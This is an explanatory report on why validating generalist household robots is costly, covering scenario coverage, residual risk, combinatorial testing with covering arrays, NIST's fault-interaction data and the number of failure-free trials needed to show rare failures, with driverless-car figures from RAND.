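# How the cost of validating robots grows with the range of environments and tasks they claim to handle

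## What validating a robot means and how claimed generality widens the task

Validating a robot means gathering evidence that it will do its job safely in the places where people will use it. For most of the history of robotics, those places were few and tightly controlled. A welding arm in a car factory works on one part, behind a fence and under fixed lighting, so its maker can test it under most of the conditions it will meet. In the 2020s, companies and laboratories began to build robots that they claim can follow spoken instructions to cook, tidy or fold laundry in homes their makers have never seen. The makers cannot test such a robot in every home, so they have to test it in a sample of conditions and use the results to argue that it will work in the rest.

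An *embodied AI system* is a machine that senses and acts in the physical world under the direction of a learned model, which is software whose behaviour comes more from training data than from hand-written rules. Driverless cars and many newer robot arms are examples. A *generalist robot* is an embodied AI system that takes instructions in ordinary language and that its makers intend for many tasks in many places. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) defines the term in nearly the same way and gives the example of a home robot that cooks, cleans and does repairs.

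### Verification, validation and certification

Engineers distinguish validation from verification. In *Product Validation*, a section of NASA's systems engineering handbook, verification proves that "the product was done right", with objective evidence for every "shall" in the requirements document. Validation proves that "the right product was done", meaning that the system works as its users expect in the environment where they intend to use it. For example, if a kitchen robot's specification says that the gripper shall never close with more than 40 newtons of force, a bench test with a force gauge can show whether the gripper meets that requirement, but not whether 40 newtons is a sensible limit when the gripper is holding a wine glass or a toddler's hand. NASA warns that systems sometimes pass verification and then fail validation, which leads to extensive rework.

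The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes standards but does not issue certificates, defines certification on its *conformity assessment* page as written assurance from an independent body that a product meets specific requirements. A certificate therefore covers only what those requirements cover. If they leave out toddlers, a robot can hold a valid certificate and still be unsuitable for a home with a toddler.

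The standard definition of validation fits generalist robots poorly. The AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency, uses ISO's wording, in which validation confirms that a product fulfils the requirements for "a specific intended use or application". Doing any chore in any home is not a specific use. In a draft technical specification on AI systems, ISO/IEC (2025) acknowledges that it is difficult to test for environments that nobody can foresee. Its example is a driverless car. Developers have tested such cars on roads full of human drivers, but as more of them enter service, each car will increasingly meet other driverless cars, and it may then be hard to know beforehand even what the correct result of a test would be.

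### A kitchen robot, its scenarios and its risk

A robot whose only job is to lift a bowl from a kitchen counter and put it in the microwave still has to work in varying conditions. An *environment factor* is one way those conditions can vary. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, use "factor" in much this sense, for a group of changes that affect a task in a common way. For example, every change of lamp or daylight falls under "lighting". Most of the ten factors below come from their list. This report adds the people in the room, because the robot can hurt them. The four values for each factor are examples.

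| Environment factor | Four values |
|---|---|
| Lighting | daylight, ceiling lamp, near-dark, glare from a window |
| Counter height | low, standard, high, split-level |
| Clutter | bare counter, a few items, crowded, stacked |
| Position of the bowl | in easy reach, at the edge, upside down, behind other things |
| Material of the bowl | plastic, ceramic, thin glass, metal |
| Grip of the counter surface | dry, damp, greasy, floury |
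| Look of the counter surface | plain, patterned, dark, mirror-like |
| Camera view | clear, partly blocked, steamed up, knocked out of line |
| People present | nobody, one adult, a small child, several people |
| Wording of the instruction | full sentence, curt command, description in place of a name, garbled |

None of these is exotic. In real-robot trials, *WISE* (2026) covers changes in working height, lighting, stray objects and the phrasing of the instruction.

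A *scenario* is one concrete course of events the robot may face, with the task and every environment factor fixed. *RoboVAST* (Pasch, Wiest and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing mobile robots, distinguishes this concrete scenario from a "logical" scenario, which gives only ranges, such as a counter between 80 and 100 centimetres high. It builds the space of possible tests by combining every robot configuration, environment and task, then removes the combinations that cannot occur. In the kitchen, for example, a bowl cannot stand behind other things on a bare counter.

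*Coverage* is the share of the relevant scenarios, or of combinations of factor values, that testing has exercised. It is hard to calculate because the total scenario space is, as Pasch and colleagues put it, "effectively unbounded". Counter height, for example, is continuous, and the table's options are countable only because we limit them to four heights. A tester who ran every valid combination in the table would have full coverage of the table but would leave many kitchen conditions untested.

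Makers can reduce the range of conditions they must validate by declaring limits. The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the stated set of conditions for which they designed a system and outside which they make no safety claim. The term comes from driving. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, mentions restrictions of place, weather and time of day, and regulators write such restrictions into permits for driverless cars. An ODD narrows the task but doesn't make it finite. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) treats a complete list of driving situations as impossible, and instead requires test cases to cover all the essential scenarios in the original design. In the ISO standard *Road Vehicles*, the ODD of a "level 5" car, one that can drive itself everywhere, is "unlimited". A robot that its maker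 describes as able to work in any home is in a similar position.

Coverage also has a blind spot, in that it counts a freak combination of conditions and an everyday one alike. *Residual risk* does not. It is the expected rate of harmful failure that remains over all the scenarios the robot will meet in use. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, define it as

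R = E[f(x)], with x drawn from P(x; φ, π).

Here x is a scenario, and f(x) is 1 if its outcome is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. P is the probability distribution over scenarios, or how often each one comes up in use. It depends on φ, the dynamics of the robot (how its body and software behave), and on π, the dynamics of the environment (how people, objects, light and everything else around the robot behave). E is the expected value, an average weighted by the probability of each scenario. Because f(x) is always 0 or 1, R is the total probability of the scenarios that end badly. Suppose the robot hurts someone only when the counter is greasy and a small child stands beside it, and always does so then. If those two conditions coincide once in 5,000 uses, R is 1/5,000, however many harmless scenarios a tester adds to the list.

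The robot's own behaviour appears in P because a robot changes the conditions it meets. If a slow robot blocks the counter, for example, people will reach around it. He and colleagues therefore assume that conditions the robot hardly influences, such as the weather, occur at their natural frequencies, and propose a reasonable worst case for those it does influence, especially human behaviour. Their definition also allows graded verdicts instead of only 0 and 1, which matters in a kitchen, where a pinched finger and a house fire would otherwise count the same.

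A good record in one house does not automatically carry over to another, because moving the robot changes π and therefore P. R may then change too, even though the software stays the same.

### More places, more tasks, more rules

Claiming that a robot works in more places adds both values and factors to the table. A new home may have a value the testers left out, such as a counter lower than any they tried, or a factor they never thought of, such as a dog. Researchers usually handle this variety one change at a time. Gao and colleagues restrict their taxonomy to "atomic" changes, loosely those that alter a single thing, and the trials in *WISE* likewise vary each factor independently. This keeps the number of trials manageable and makes a failure easy to trace to its cause. But it doesn't show what happens when conditions are combined, such as near-dark and a greasy counter, and the argument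 about exponential growth concerns only such combinations.

Adding tasks makes validation harder in a different way, because each task has its own standard of success. *Validating Generalist Robots with Situation Calculus and STL Falsification* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with four objects (bread, a plate, a microwave and a table) and four operations (put, open, close, turn on). Single steps are easy to judge, since bread can go on a plate but a plate cannot go on bread. Sequences are harder because one step can make the next impossible, as when a plan closes the microwave door before putting the plate inside. Moving the plate also moves whatever lies on it, so a checker that follows each object separately will lose track of the bread. And an instruction can be incoherent in itself, such as one to put the bread on the plate when there is no bread. Li and colleagues conclude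 that a tester has to reason about the whole task and about which starting conditions make it possible.

The task may not even be specified in advance. The benchmark *RobotAgentBench* (2026) includes household scenarios, such as preparing dinner or getting ready for guests, in which the robot receives no task list. It has to explore the home, work out what needs doing and for whom, and put the steps in order, such as taking food out of the refrigerator before putting it in the microwave. Because the tasks depend on the home and the people who live there, a tester cannot list tasks and environments separately and then pair each task with each environment.

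The rules for what counts as safe also multiply, which is probably the least familiar part of the problem. Robotics has traditionally focused on physical safety. Engineers define forbidden physical states, such as a collision, a fall, or too much force on a human partner, and design the robot to avoid them, an approach supported by decades of mathematics. Sinha and colleagues argue that generalist robots also face contextual hazards, in which safety depends on the wider situation as it changes. A person who tells a robot to clean the kitchen expects, without saying so, that it will not mix bleach with ammonia. An uncut blueberry is safe to hand to an adult but dangerous to hand to a one-year-old, and peanuts are dangerous to serve to a guest who is allergic to them. The robot could cause harm in all of these cases without moving too fast or pressing too hard, and the danger cannot be detected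 from the geometry of the scene.

The same is true of the bowl in the running example. He and colleagues mention robots that might start a fire by heating a metal bowl in a microwave. A robot that carries out the instruction flawlessly with the metal bowl has failed, because the correct behaviour is to refuse or ask. In the formula, the extra rules need not add scenarios, but they change the verdicts f(x) on existing ones, so a tester who does not know a rule will record a dangerous run as a success. Sinha and colleagues also point out that semantic hazards, which depend on what objects are and mean, tend to cause harm later, so a trial that ends when the robot has laid a blanket on a space heater will look like a success.

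Sinha and colleagues call enumerating the long tail of such constraints "infeasible" and look to methods that learn the constraints from data. They support this with well-chosen examples rather than a count, and the examples allow a milder reading. One rule about choking covers the blueberry, the grape and the button, so there may be endless dangerous cases but fairly few principles behind them. That would make the rules easier to write, but it would help much less with testing, because a tester still has to find out whether the robot applies the choking rule to a grape it has never seen, held by a child who is only half in view.

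Li and colleagues describe driving, by contrast, as a field with a well-defined ODD and fixed criteria of correctness, which are to reach the destination and hit nothing. This somewhat overstates how well defined the ODD is and how fixed the criteria are, since traffic changes as driverless cars multiply, according to ISO/IEC. Still, the goal of driving is the same in each city, so a developer who expands to a new one keeps most of f while π changes. The maker of a household robot that learns to cook after learning to tidy has to revise both.

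### The claim of exponential growth

He and colleagues write that because so many variables describe real environments, "the number of scenarios that need to be considered grows exponentially". They attribute this to the *curse of dimensionality*, in which each additional variable multiplies the number of combinations. Their examples are a driverless car that must cope with different cities, weather and road layouts, and a household robot that must cope with different homes and different ways of dealing with people. Their paper is a Perspective, a piece of argument, and they take the exponential growth as a premise from earlier work and do not measure it. They then recommend proving that residual risk lies below a set threshold instead of proving every scenario safe.

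The premise can conflate three separate questions: how many distinct situations exist, how many trials give a stated confidence that failures are rare, and how much computation a mathematical proof of safety takes. He and colleagues mention exponential growth in connection with each. They cite the number of scenarios, the statistical noise in one method of training driverless cars as dangerous events become rarer, and the running time of some proof methods.

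The number of trials a tester needs does not necessarily grow with the number of possible scenarios. An opinion poll does not need more respondents in a country with more inhabitants, and the same would be true of trials if a tester could draw scenarios at random from P. The number of trials would then depend on how rare a failure the tester wants to rule out. The two counts are separate in the test campaign that Pasch and colleagues report, which ran each of 5,480 configurations of a simulated navigation robot and its surroundings twenty times. This made more than 100,000 runs in all, and the repetition was needed because a single run cannot distinguish a systematic failure from bad luck. A proof, by contrast, can cover a whole continuous range of counter heights at once, and the computation it requires depends heavily on the size of the learned model.

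A learned system can succeed even when it faces a vast number of possible situations. He and colleagues credit deep learning with breaking through the curse of dimensionality in Go, where no program could examine every position. They think the problem remains unsolved when the environment is complex and failures are also rare. Both conditions usually hold for a robot that is good enough to sell.

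The claim of exponential growth leaves the variable unspecified. The natural reading is the number of environment factors, since each new row in the table of kitchen factors multiplies the number of combinations. The work grows more slowly with the number of places: a maker who runs a separate test campaign in each new city does twice the work for twice the cities, or less if the cities resemble one another. For tasks, the growth depends on whether they are independent. Ten unrelated chores may need only ten sets of tests, but if the robot can combine them in any order, the number of possible sequences multiplies with every step.

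## Counting combinations of conditions, and whether they all need testing

If each of k environment factors can take v values, there are v^k combinations. The kitchen robot has ten factors with four values each, which gives 4^10 = 1,048,576 combinations. Testing each one for a minute, day and night, would take about two years. An eleventh factor with four values, such as which pet is in the room, would quadruple the total, and testing would take about eight years. The work grows exponentially with k because each new factor multiplies it by v.

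The total grows more slowly with v. Giving all ten factors a fifth value raises it to 5^10, or 9,765,625, which is about nine times as many, while giving just one factor a fifth value adds only a quarter. The total does not depend on the number of homes. If a maker sells the robot into a thousand more kitchens that differ only in the ten listed factors, and only within the listed values, each kitchen already matches one of the 1,048,576 combinations.

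For factors that vary continuously, such as counter height and brightness, the equivalent count is the *covering number*, the smallest number of test points that leaves every possible condition within a chosen distance of at least one of them. If d continuous factors are scaled so that each has a range of length L, and tests are spaced e apart along each range, each factor needs about L/e points and all of them together need about (L/e)^d. For counters between 80 and 100 centimetres high, a 5-centimetre spacing gives four points, with every height within 2.5 centimetres of one of them. Ten factors with four points each again need 4^10 tests, about a million. Halving the spacing doubles the points for each factor and so multiplies the total by 2^10, to just over a billion.

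Testing a robot at spaced points gives information about the gaps between them only if the robot's behaviour changes gradually. Suppose a tester knows that the clearance between the gripper and a person's hand changes by at most 2 millimetres for each centimetre of counter height. A run at 90 centimetres that leaves 10 millimetres of clearance then rules out contact at every height between 85 and 95 centimetres. Without such a limit, no finite number of tests is enough, because a failure could lie between any two tested points.

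Both formulas correctly count the conditions that could occur, and both grow exponentially with the number of factors. But a tester has to try all those conditions only if a failure can depend on all ten factors at once.

### How many factors it takes to trigger a failure

In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) give the example of a microwave oven whose control software fails when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes. Any test that includes both settings will reveal the fault, whatever the other settings are, so a set of tests that covers every pair of settings is certain to reveal it. If no fault in a system needs more than n conditions to trigger it, testing every combination of n conditions is in effect as good as testing everything. They add that this holds only if each variable has few values and behaviour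 does not depend on complicated sequences of events, and both requirements are hard for robots to meet.

How many conditions must combine to trigger a real fault is an empirical question. According to NIST's guide, *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), nobody had studied it before the agency began to in 1999. The first records it used were of medical devices recalled over software faults between 1983 and 1997, which Wallace and Kuhn drew from US Food and Drug Administration files for *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software* (2001). The devices included insulin pumps, pacemakers and anaesthesia machines. Their manufacturers had recalled them voluntarily, and none of the faults had killed or seriously injured anyone.

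Wallace and Kuhn could work out the type of fault for 342 of the recalls, and 109 of those reports had enough detail to count the conditions that triggered the failure. Only three of the 109 failures needed more than two conditions. In a typical two-condition case, a ventilator could fail when its altitude setting was 0 metres and the flow was below 2.2 litres a minute. The most complicated case needed four conditions. A pump's error could appear if a patient had received a dose on demand, 31 days had passed, nobody had changed the pump's time setting, and the battery was charged.

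Researchers then made the same count for other software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo analysed 329 error reports from the development of a NASA system that gathers and stores scientific data. Kuhn and Reilly had already examined the bug databases of the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server. Two later studies covered network-security software and a module of TCAS, the system that warns pilots of a collision. The researchers had planted the errors in the TCAS module themselves. The percentages below, which Kuhn, Kacker and Lei collected, are cumulative.

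| Factors needed to trigger the failure | Medical devices | Browser | Server | NASA database | Network security | TCAS (planted errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 | 17 | not reported |
| Two or fewer | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 | 62 | 53 |
| Three or fewer | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 | 87 | 74 |
| Four or fewer | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 | 89 |
| Five or fewer | 100 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
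| Six or fewer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

NIST calls this pattern the *interaction rule*. Most failures come from one factor or two together, progressively fewer come from three or more, and nearly all come from six or fewer. In a larger set of 3,045 denial-of-service vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker take a system offline), 93 per cent needed one factor and none needed more than three. According to NIST's *Combinatorial testing*, a page updated in 2025, no failure involving more than six factors has turned up since.

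The six columns differ considerably in their upper rows. Testing only pairs of conditions would have caught 97 per cent of the countable medical-device faults but only about half of the planted TCAS errors. The columns agree at the bottom of the table, and the rule's usefulness depends on that agreement.

The way people write programs may explain the pattern. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei examined 7,685 branching statements in avionics software, the "if" and "while" lines that determine what a program does next. About 74 per cent of them depended on a single variable and 98 per cent on three or fewer, although one depended on 19. If a program's decisions rarely depend on more than a few variables, its faults should rarely do so either. The match is only rough, because most of the recorded failures depended on more variables than the branches did, and they offer the explanation only as a possibility.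 It also would not apply to a neural network, whose decisions do not come from branching statements that a programmer wrote.

The mix of failures may also change as a product matures. Kuhn (2023) argues in *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods*, a set of NIST conference slides, that with more testing and more users, the remaining errors become harder to find and fewer of them have a single cause. In 2004, however, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo found, to their surprise, that medical devices already on the market had simpler failures than software still in development. If the later view is right, a robot good enough to sell will have a larger share of multi-factor failures than the prototypes its makers learned from.

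### Covering arrays

If failures involve only a few factors, a tester can aim for *t-way coverage*, in which every combination of values of any t factors appears in at least one test. A compact list of tests with this coverage is a *covering array*. The example below has three factors with two values each and covers all pairs. It has the same structure as an array for three on-off switches in the NIST guide.

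| Test | Lighting | Counter | Child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bright | dry | absent |
| 2 | bright | greasy | present |
| 3 | dim | dry | present |
| 4 | dim | greasy | absent |

Any two of the three factor columns contain all four possible pairs of values. The array takes four tests, where full testing would take eight, but it leaves out some triples. No test has a dim light, a greasy counter and a child present, so a failure that occurs only when all three are combined would go unnoticed.

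The saving grows quickly with the number of factors, because one test covers many combinations at once. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair can take 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, so there are 720 combinations to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, one for each pair, so at least 720/45 = 16 tests are needed. By the same calculation, t-way coverage needs at least v^t tests for any t.

| Coverage of the kitchen robot's ten factors | Combinations to cover | Lower bound on tests | Tests needed in practice |
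|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 720 | 16 | 21 to 24 |
| Every triple | 7,680 | 64 | at most 151 |
| Every six-way combination | 860,160 | 4,096 | roughly 8,000 to 12,000 |
| Everything | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

The lower bound cannot usually be achieved. With four values per factor, 16 tests cover all pairs for up to five factors, but *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) lists 21 as the minimum for seven, so ten need at least 21. In *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (2010), Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues found a list of 24 tests that covers all pairs for twelve such factors, which is also enough for ten. The figure of 151 for triples is from *Practical Combinatorial Testing*. The six-way figure is only a rule of thumb, based on a remark by Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo that real arrays may need two to three times the lower bound. At a minute per test, the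 pairs would take less than half an hour, the triples two and a half hours, and the six-way combinations about a week.

For fixed t and v, the size of a covering array grows with the logarithm of k, so doubling the number of factors adds a roughly constant number of tests. NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* gives sizes for four-way coverage of factors with six values each. Five factors take 1,628 tests, ten take 3,713 and twenty take 6,015. Each doubling adds a little over 2,000 tests, whereas going from ten factors to twenty multiplies the full number of combinations by about 60 million. Adding the pet as an eleventh factor quadrupled the kitchen robot's total, but covering every pair requires no extra tests, because the 24-test array already has room for twelve factors.

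In the expression v^t log k, the number of tests grows exponentially with t, the number of factors that interact, rather than with k, the total number of factors. Each step up in t multiplies the tests by about v. The disagreement over exponential growth therefore depends on whether t stays fixed as makers widen the range of conditions. If a robot with thirty relevant factors still fails only through combinations of six or fewer, the number of tests grows very slowly with the number of factors. If failures involve more factors as the list gets longer, t rises with k and the number of tests again grows exponentially with k, and when t = k the covering array contains every combination.

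Random testing is easier to organise than the array, but its coverage is less complete. By simple probability, 151 random tests of the kitchen robot would cover about 91 per cent of the triples, against 100 per cent for the array. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei put complete coverage at more than 900 random tests. Most of the benefit comes from varying many conditions at once, which both methods do, but only the array guarantees that every triple is tested.

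### Trials on driving functions

Klück, Li and colleagues (2023), in *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, used covering arrays to test two prototypes of an automatic emergency-braking system in simulation. They took their scenarios from the test protocols of Euro NCAP, the European car-safety assessment body, with one to three other vehicles, up to two pedestrians and a range of speeds and positions. The array for pairs had 978 tests and the array for triples had 21,418.

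For comparison, Klück and colleagues ran ten batches of 978 random tests and ten batches of roughly 1,000 tests generated by a search algorithm. The algorithm favours the scenarios that came closest to a crash and recombines them to find worse ones. The team recorded which of five crash types each method produced. One type was running into the vehicle in front, and the other four were frontal and side collisions with each of the two pedestrians.

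On the first braking system, the pairwise array missed one of the five crash types, running into the vehicle in front. The three-way array found all five, although that type occurred in 2 of its 21,418 tests. The search produced far more crashes, averaging 198 per batch against 36 for the pairwise array and 39 for a random batch, mainly by returning to weaknesses it had already found. But one of its ten batches did find all five types, in 1,005 tests.

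The arrays had a clearer advantage on the second system. Both arrays found all five types, while neither the search nor the random tests produced a frontal collision with the second pedestrian. That collision occurred in 286 tests in the three-way array, or 1.3 per cent. If it had been as common in the random batches, they would have contained about 130 cases, so chance cannot explain its absence. The random tests must have been spread over the scenarios differently, perhaps because the researchers drew each value independently and then discarded the impossible combinations.

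Klück and colleagues conclude that the methods complement each other. They suggest search for finding failures quickly during development, and covering arrays for final assessment and certification, where coverage matters. That seems reasonable, but the result supports three-way testing less strongly than it first appears to. The three-way array was about twice the size of all ten search batches together, so some of its success may be due to size alone. The five crash types are also a coarse measure, because crashes of the same type can have many causes, and finding one does not mean finding the rest. The scenarios varied only the moving objects, not the road layout, and Klück and colleagues did not check the simulator against real driving.

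Their pairwise array covered every pair, but only 42 per cent of triples, 13 per cent of four-way combinations and 4 per cent of five-way ones. The random batches averaged 80, 34, 11 and 3 per cent respectively. If failures of driving systems often require four or five factors together, a pairwise array is hardly better than random tests at triggering them.

An earlier analysis of two emergency-braking systems, *Analysing Experimental Results Obtained when Applying Search-based Testing* (Kluck, Wotawa and colleagues, 2021), found that at least four parameters had to interact to produce critical scenarios with high probability. Smaller arrays may still have succeeded because they contain many four-way combinations by chance, but the result suggests that testing should not stop at three-way coverage. The 2023 paper leaves open what combination strength driving functions require.

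Other trials are encouraging but not conclusive. NIST's *Autonomous Systems* page, which collects work in this area, includes a 2022 study by Birkemeyer and colleagues of driver-assistance systems with planted faults. Choosing scenarios by interaction coverage significantly reduced the testing effort and was still effective at catching the faults. *Applying CT-FLA for AEB Function Testing* (2023) reports that working backwards from crashes in simulated braking tests can help identify the combinations of values that led to them. Doing this on a large scale would show how many factors usually combine to cause a driving system to crash. Testers have also begun to apply combinatorial tests to learned robot controllers such as GR00T.

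### Where the reply weakens for robots

The evidence for the interaction rule comes entirely from conventional software. Kuhn's 2023 slides list, as an unanswered research question, whether the failures of autonomous systems also involve only one to six factors. Failures in systems that use neural networks may involve more. In ordinary software, a fault is typically a wrong instruction, and the failure appears whenever a few conditions lead the program to it. In a learned model, many conditions can each make a correct decision slightly less likely. Dim light, steam on the camera, a patterned counter and a thin glass bowl might each reduce the robot's margin for error without causing a failure alone. If the robot drops the bowl only when seven such conditions coincide, a six-way array will include every group of six but need not include a test with all seven.

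Neural networks also make input coverage more attractive, because the older alternatives do not work for them. Aviation engineers judge their tests by whether they have exercised every decision in the code. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021) point out in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* that a neural network's code stays the same and the training data determine its behaviour. They propose measuring which combinations of inputs a set of tests contains. In their small example, four tests of four on-off factors include 19 of the 24 possible pairs, or 79 per cent, and a tester should look for problems in the five missing pairs. A robot maker could calculate the same figure from existing test logs without building a covering array. NIST describes assuring systems with neural networks as an unsolved problem, and suggests that input coverage may be the only way to judge whether their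 tests are adequate. It recommends five-way to seven-way testing. For the kitchen robot, seven-way coverage would need at least 16,384 tests.

One experiment in Kuhn's slides connects missing combinations with a move to a new place. Researchers trained a model to recognise aircraft in satellite images of Southern California, and its performance dropped when they applied it to Northern California. A model trained in the north performed no worse when they applied it to the south, though it had learned from half as many images. The researchers described each image by 12 features with three ranges of values each. About 12 per cent of the feature pairs in the northern images never occurred in the southern ones, while 2 per cent of the southern pairs were missing from the northern images. Both places had the same list of factors, so v^k was unchanged, but the southern model still met pairs it had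 never seen. This is one comparison between two data sets, and Kuhn says the link between missing combinations and accuracy needs much more work. It suggests that a thousand similar kitchens could be harder for a robot than the bare count implies, if its makers trained and tested it on a narrow selection of them.

Continuous factors cause a different problem, because a covering array needs a short list of values. Testers therefore divide each range into bands and assume that the system behaves the same way throughout a band. In conventional software, they can often find the right boundaries in the specification or the code. A pump with a limit at 300 units, for instance, needs one test below 300 and one above. A learned model has no such written boundaries, and the robot may manage counters at 90 and 95 centimetres but fail at 93. Finer bands partly solve this but require many more tests.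 Dividing each of the ten factors into eight bands instead of four raises the lower bound for six-way coverage from 4,096 tests to 8^6 = 262,144, or about six months of one-minute tests. This is a 64-fold increase, compared with a 1,024-fold increase in the full count of combinations.

Using covering arrays also means assuming that a combination that triggers a failure does so every time. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Testing*, note that the same driving test can end differently when testers repeat it, even in the same simulator. Running each test twenty times, as Pasch and colleagues did, would turn 4,096 kitchen tests into 81,920 runs, which would take nearly two months. The number of repeats depends on how rare a failure the tester wants to detect in each condition. Repeating tests multiplies the total number of runs but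 does not change how fast that total grows with the number of factors.

Household tasks also depend on the order of steps. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo warned in 2004 that combinatorial testing may work less well for software like that of the Mars Pathfinder mission, in which a complex series of events caused critical processes to block one another. The plan that closes the microwave too early is a household example, since only the order of its steps is wrong. NIST has since developed arrays that cover orders of events, but using them adds tests to those above.

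Somebody then has to judge the results. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei observe that 1,000 test inputs are of little help to a tester who does not know the correct output for each. Covering arrays can ensure that testing includes dangerous conditions, such as the metal bowl, but a tester still has to notice the danger.

The most serious weakness is probably that the list of factors may be incomplete. If nobody has listed "dog" as a factor, even full six-way coverage of the others doesn't show how the robot behaves around dogs, because every test runs with however many dogs the laboratory happens to have, presumably none. Leaving out a value of a listed factor has the same effect. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost because its horizontal velocity was higher than Ariane 4's, and software carried over from the older rocket failed to convert the larger number. Testing combinations within Ariane 4's range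 would not have revealed this fault, which depended on only one factor, but a single test at Ariane 5's velocity could have.

### A crash with two factors, or four

In 2016 a Tesla using its Autopilot driver-assistance system drove into a white truck, and the car's driver died. NIST's page on autonomous systems describes the crash as a very rare combination of four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. In his slides, Kuhn counts two factors in a camera's failure to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. An engineer who measured the contrast between truck and sky could count those two as one. None of these counts includes the human driver, whom Tesla expected to keep watching the road.

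If we count two factors in the failure, a pairwise array that listed truck colour and sky brightness would have included the fatal combination. If we count four, the tester would have needed a four-way array and would also have had to think of listing the truck's height and angle. With four values per factor, a pairwise array needs at least 16 tests, while a four-way array needs at least 256. The number of factors in a failure therefore depends partly on the failure and partly on how the analyst defines the factors, and the interaction rule holds more easily when those factors are broad.

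The NIST records contain the same ambiguity, because the bug reports for the browser and the server sometimes left unclear whether a condition was necessary or incidental. The researchers counted the doubtful conditions, so some of the six-factor failures may have involved fewer. The counts could also be too low, because people who report a bug leave out conditions they did not notice or took for granted. This is a bigger concern for a robot in a kitchen than for a web server, whose settings are all on file.

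Failure records also under-represent failures that require many conditions at once, since these take longer to occur. If each condition holds a tenth of the time, independently of the others, two particular conditions coincide once in 100 uses, six once in a million, and seven once in ten million. A record without seven-factor failures may mean that the system has none, or that it has not run for long enough. The best evidence free of this bias comes from programs small enough to test completely, which excludes household robots. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, multiple studies have found that four-way to six-way coverage caught every fault that exhaustive testing did, although NIST adds that there is no guarantee of finding all defects.

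Difficult conditions in a real kitchen are not independent. Cooking dinner tends to bring steam, clutter, a greasy counter, poor evening light and hungry children all at once, so seven difficult conditions may occur together on an ordinary evening. If the conditions were independent, that combination would occur only once in ten million uses and would hardly affect residual risk.

For many kinds of software, the records justify rejecting the step in the argument for exponential growth that goes from "there are a million combinations" to "we must test a million combinations". They do not establish that six is the right number of conditions to combine when testing a robot controlled by a learned model. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo suggested finding the right number for a new class of system by collecting its failures over a long period, counting the factors in each, and testing one level above the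 highest count. If no failure needed more than four factors, five-way coverage would be a sensible target. For robots, this would require failure reports that give the lighting, the clutter, the wording of the instruction and everything else on the list. The medical-device reports were rarely that detailed. Of the 342 that Wallace and Kuhn could classify, 233 were too vague to count the conditions, and many gave the cause only as "software error". A robot that stores its camera images and the forces on its joints could provide much better evidence, if somebody goes through its failures and counts the conditions involved in each.

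## How many trials are needed to show that failures are rare

A covering array helps a tester find failures, but it cannot show how rare they are. A kitchen robot that passes every test in the array might still fail once in a thousand uses or once in a million. To put a limit on residual risk, the tester needs enough trials, with the same mix of conditions as real use.

### The zero-failure rule

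Suppose a robot fails in each trial with probability p, and the outcome of one trial has no bearing on the next. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − p and through n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A long run without failure is therefore evidence that p is small, because a robot with a larger p would probably have failed by then. By convention, testers rule out any p that would make a clean run less than 5 per cent likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

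n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln(0.05) is very nearly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p.

To support a claim that the kitchen robot drops fewer than one bowl in 10,000, the formula requires 29,956 bowls without a drop. At a minute per bowl, that takes about three weeks of testing day and night. Drug regulators use the same arithmetic to calculate a limit on the rate of a side effect from the number of patients tested. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, if none of n patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the upper limit on its rate is 3/n.

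Here, "95 per cent confidence" means that a robot with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass the test only 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that a robot that has passed is 95 per cent likely to be reliable enough, because that chance also depends on how reliable such robots tend to be.

Good robots can also fail this test. A robot that fails once in 20,000 bowls, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 without a drop. To pass nine times out of ten, a robot has to fail less than once in about 284,000 bowls, which is one twenty-eighth of the permitted rate. A tester can decide in advance to allow one failure, but the test then takes about 47,000 bowls, or about 63,000 if two failures are allowed.

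### Driverless cars and the 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US research organisation RAND, applied the rule to driverless cars by treating each mile as a trial. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven, so p is 1.09 × 10^−8 and 3/p is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

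Those miles would show only that the cars are no more deadly than human drivers, and only if the cars killed nobody over that distance. Kalra and Paddock therefore asked two harder questions: how far the cars must drive to measure their failure rate to within 20 per cent, and how far they must drive to show that they are 20 per cent safer than people.

| Aim, with 95 per cent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
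|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no worse than human drivers', with no such event in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate like human drivers' to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20 per cent better than human drivers', with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

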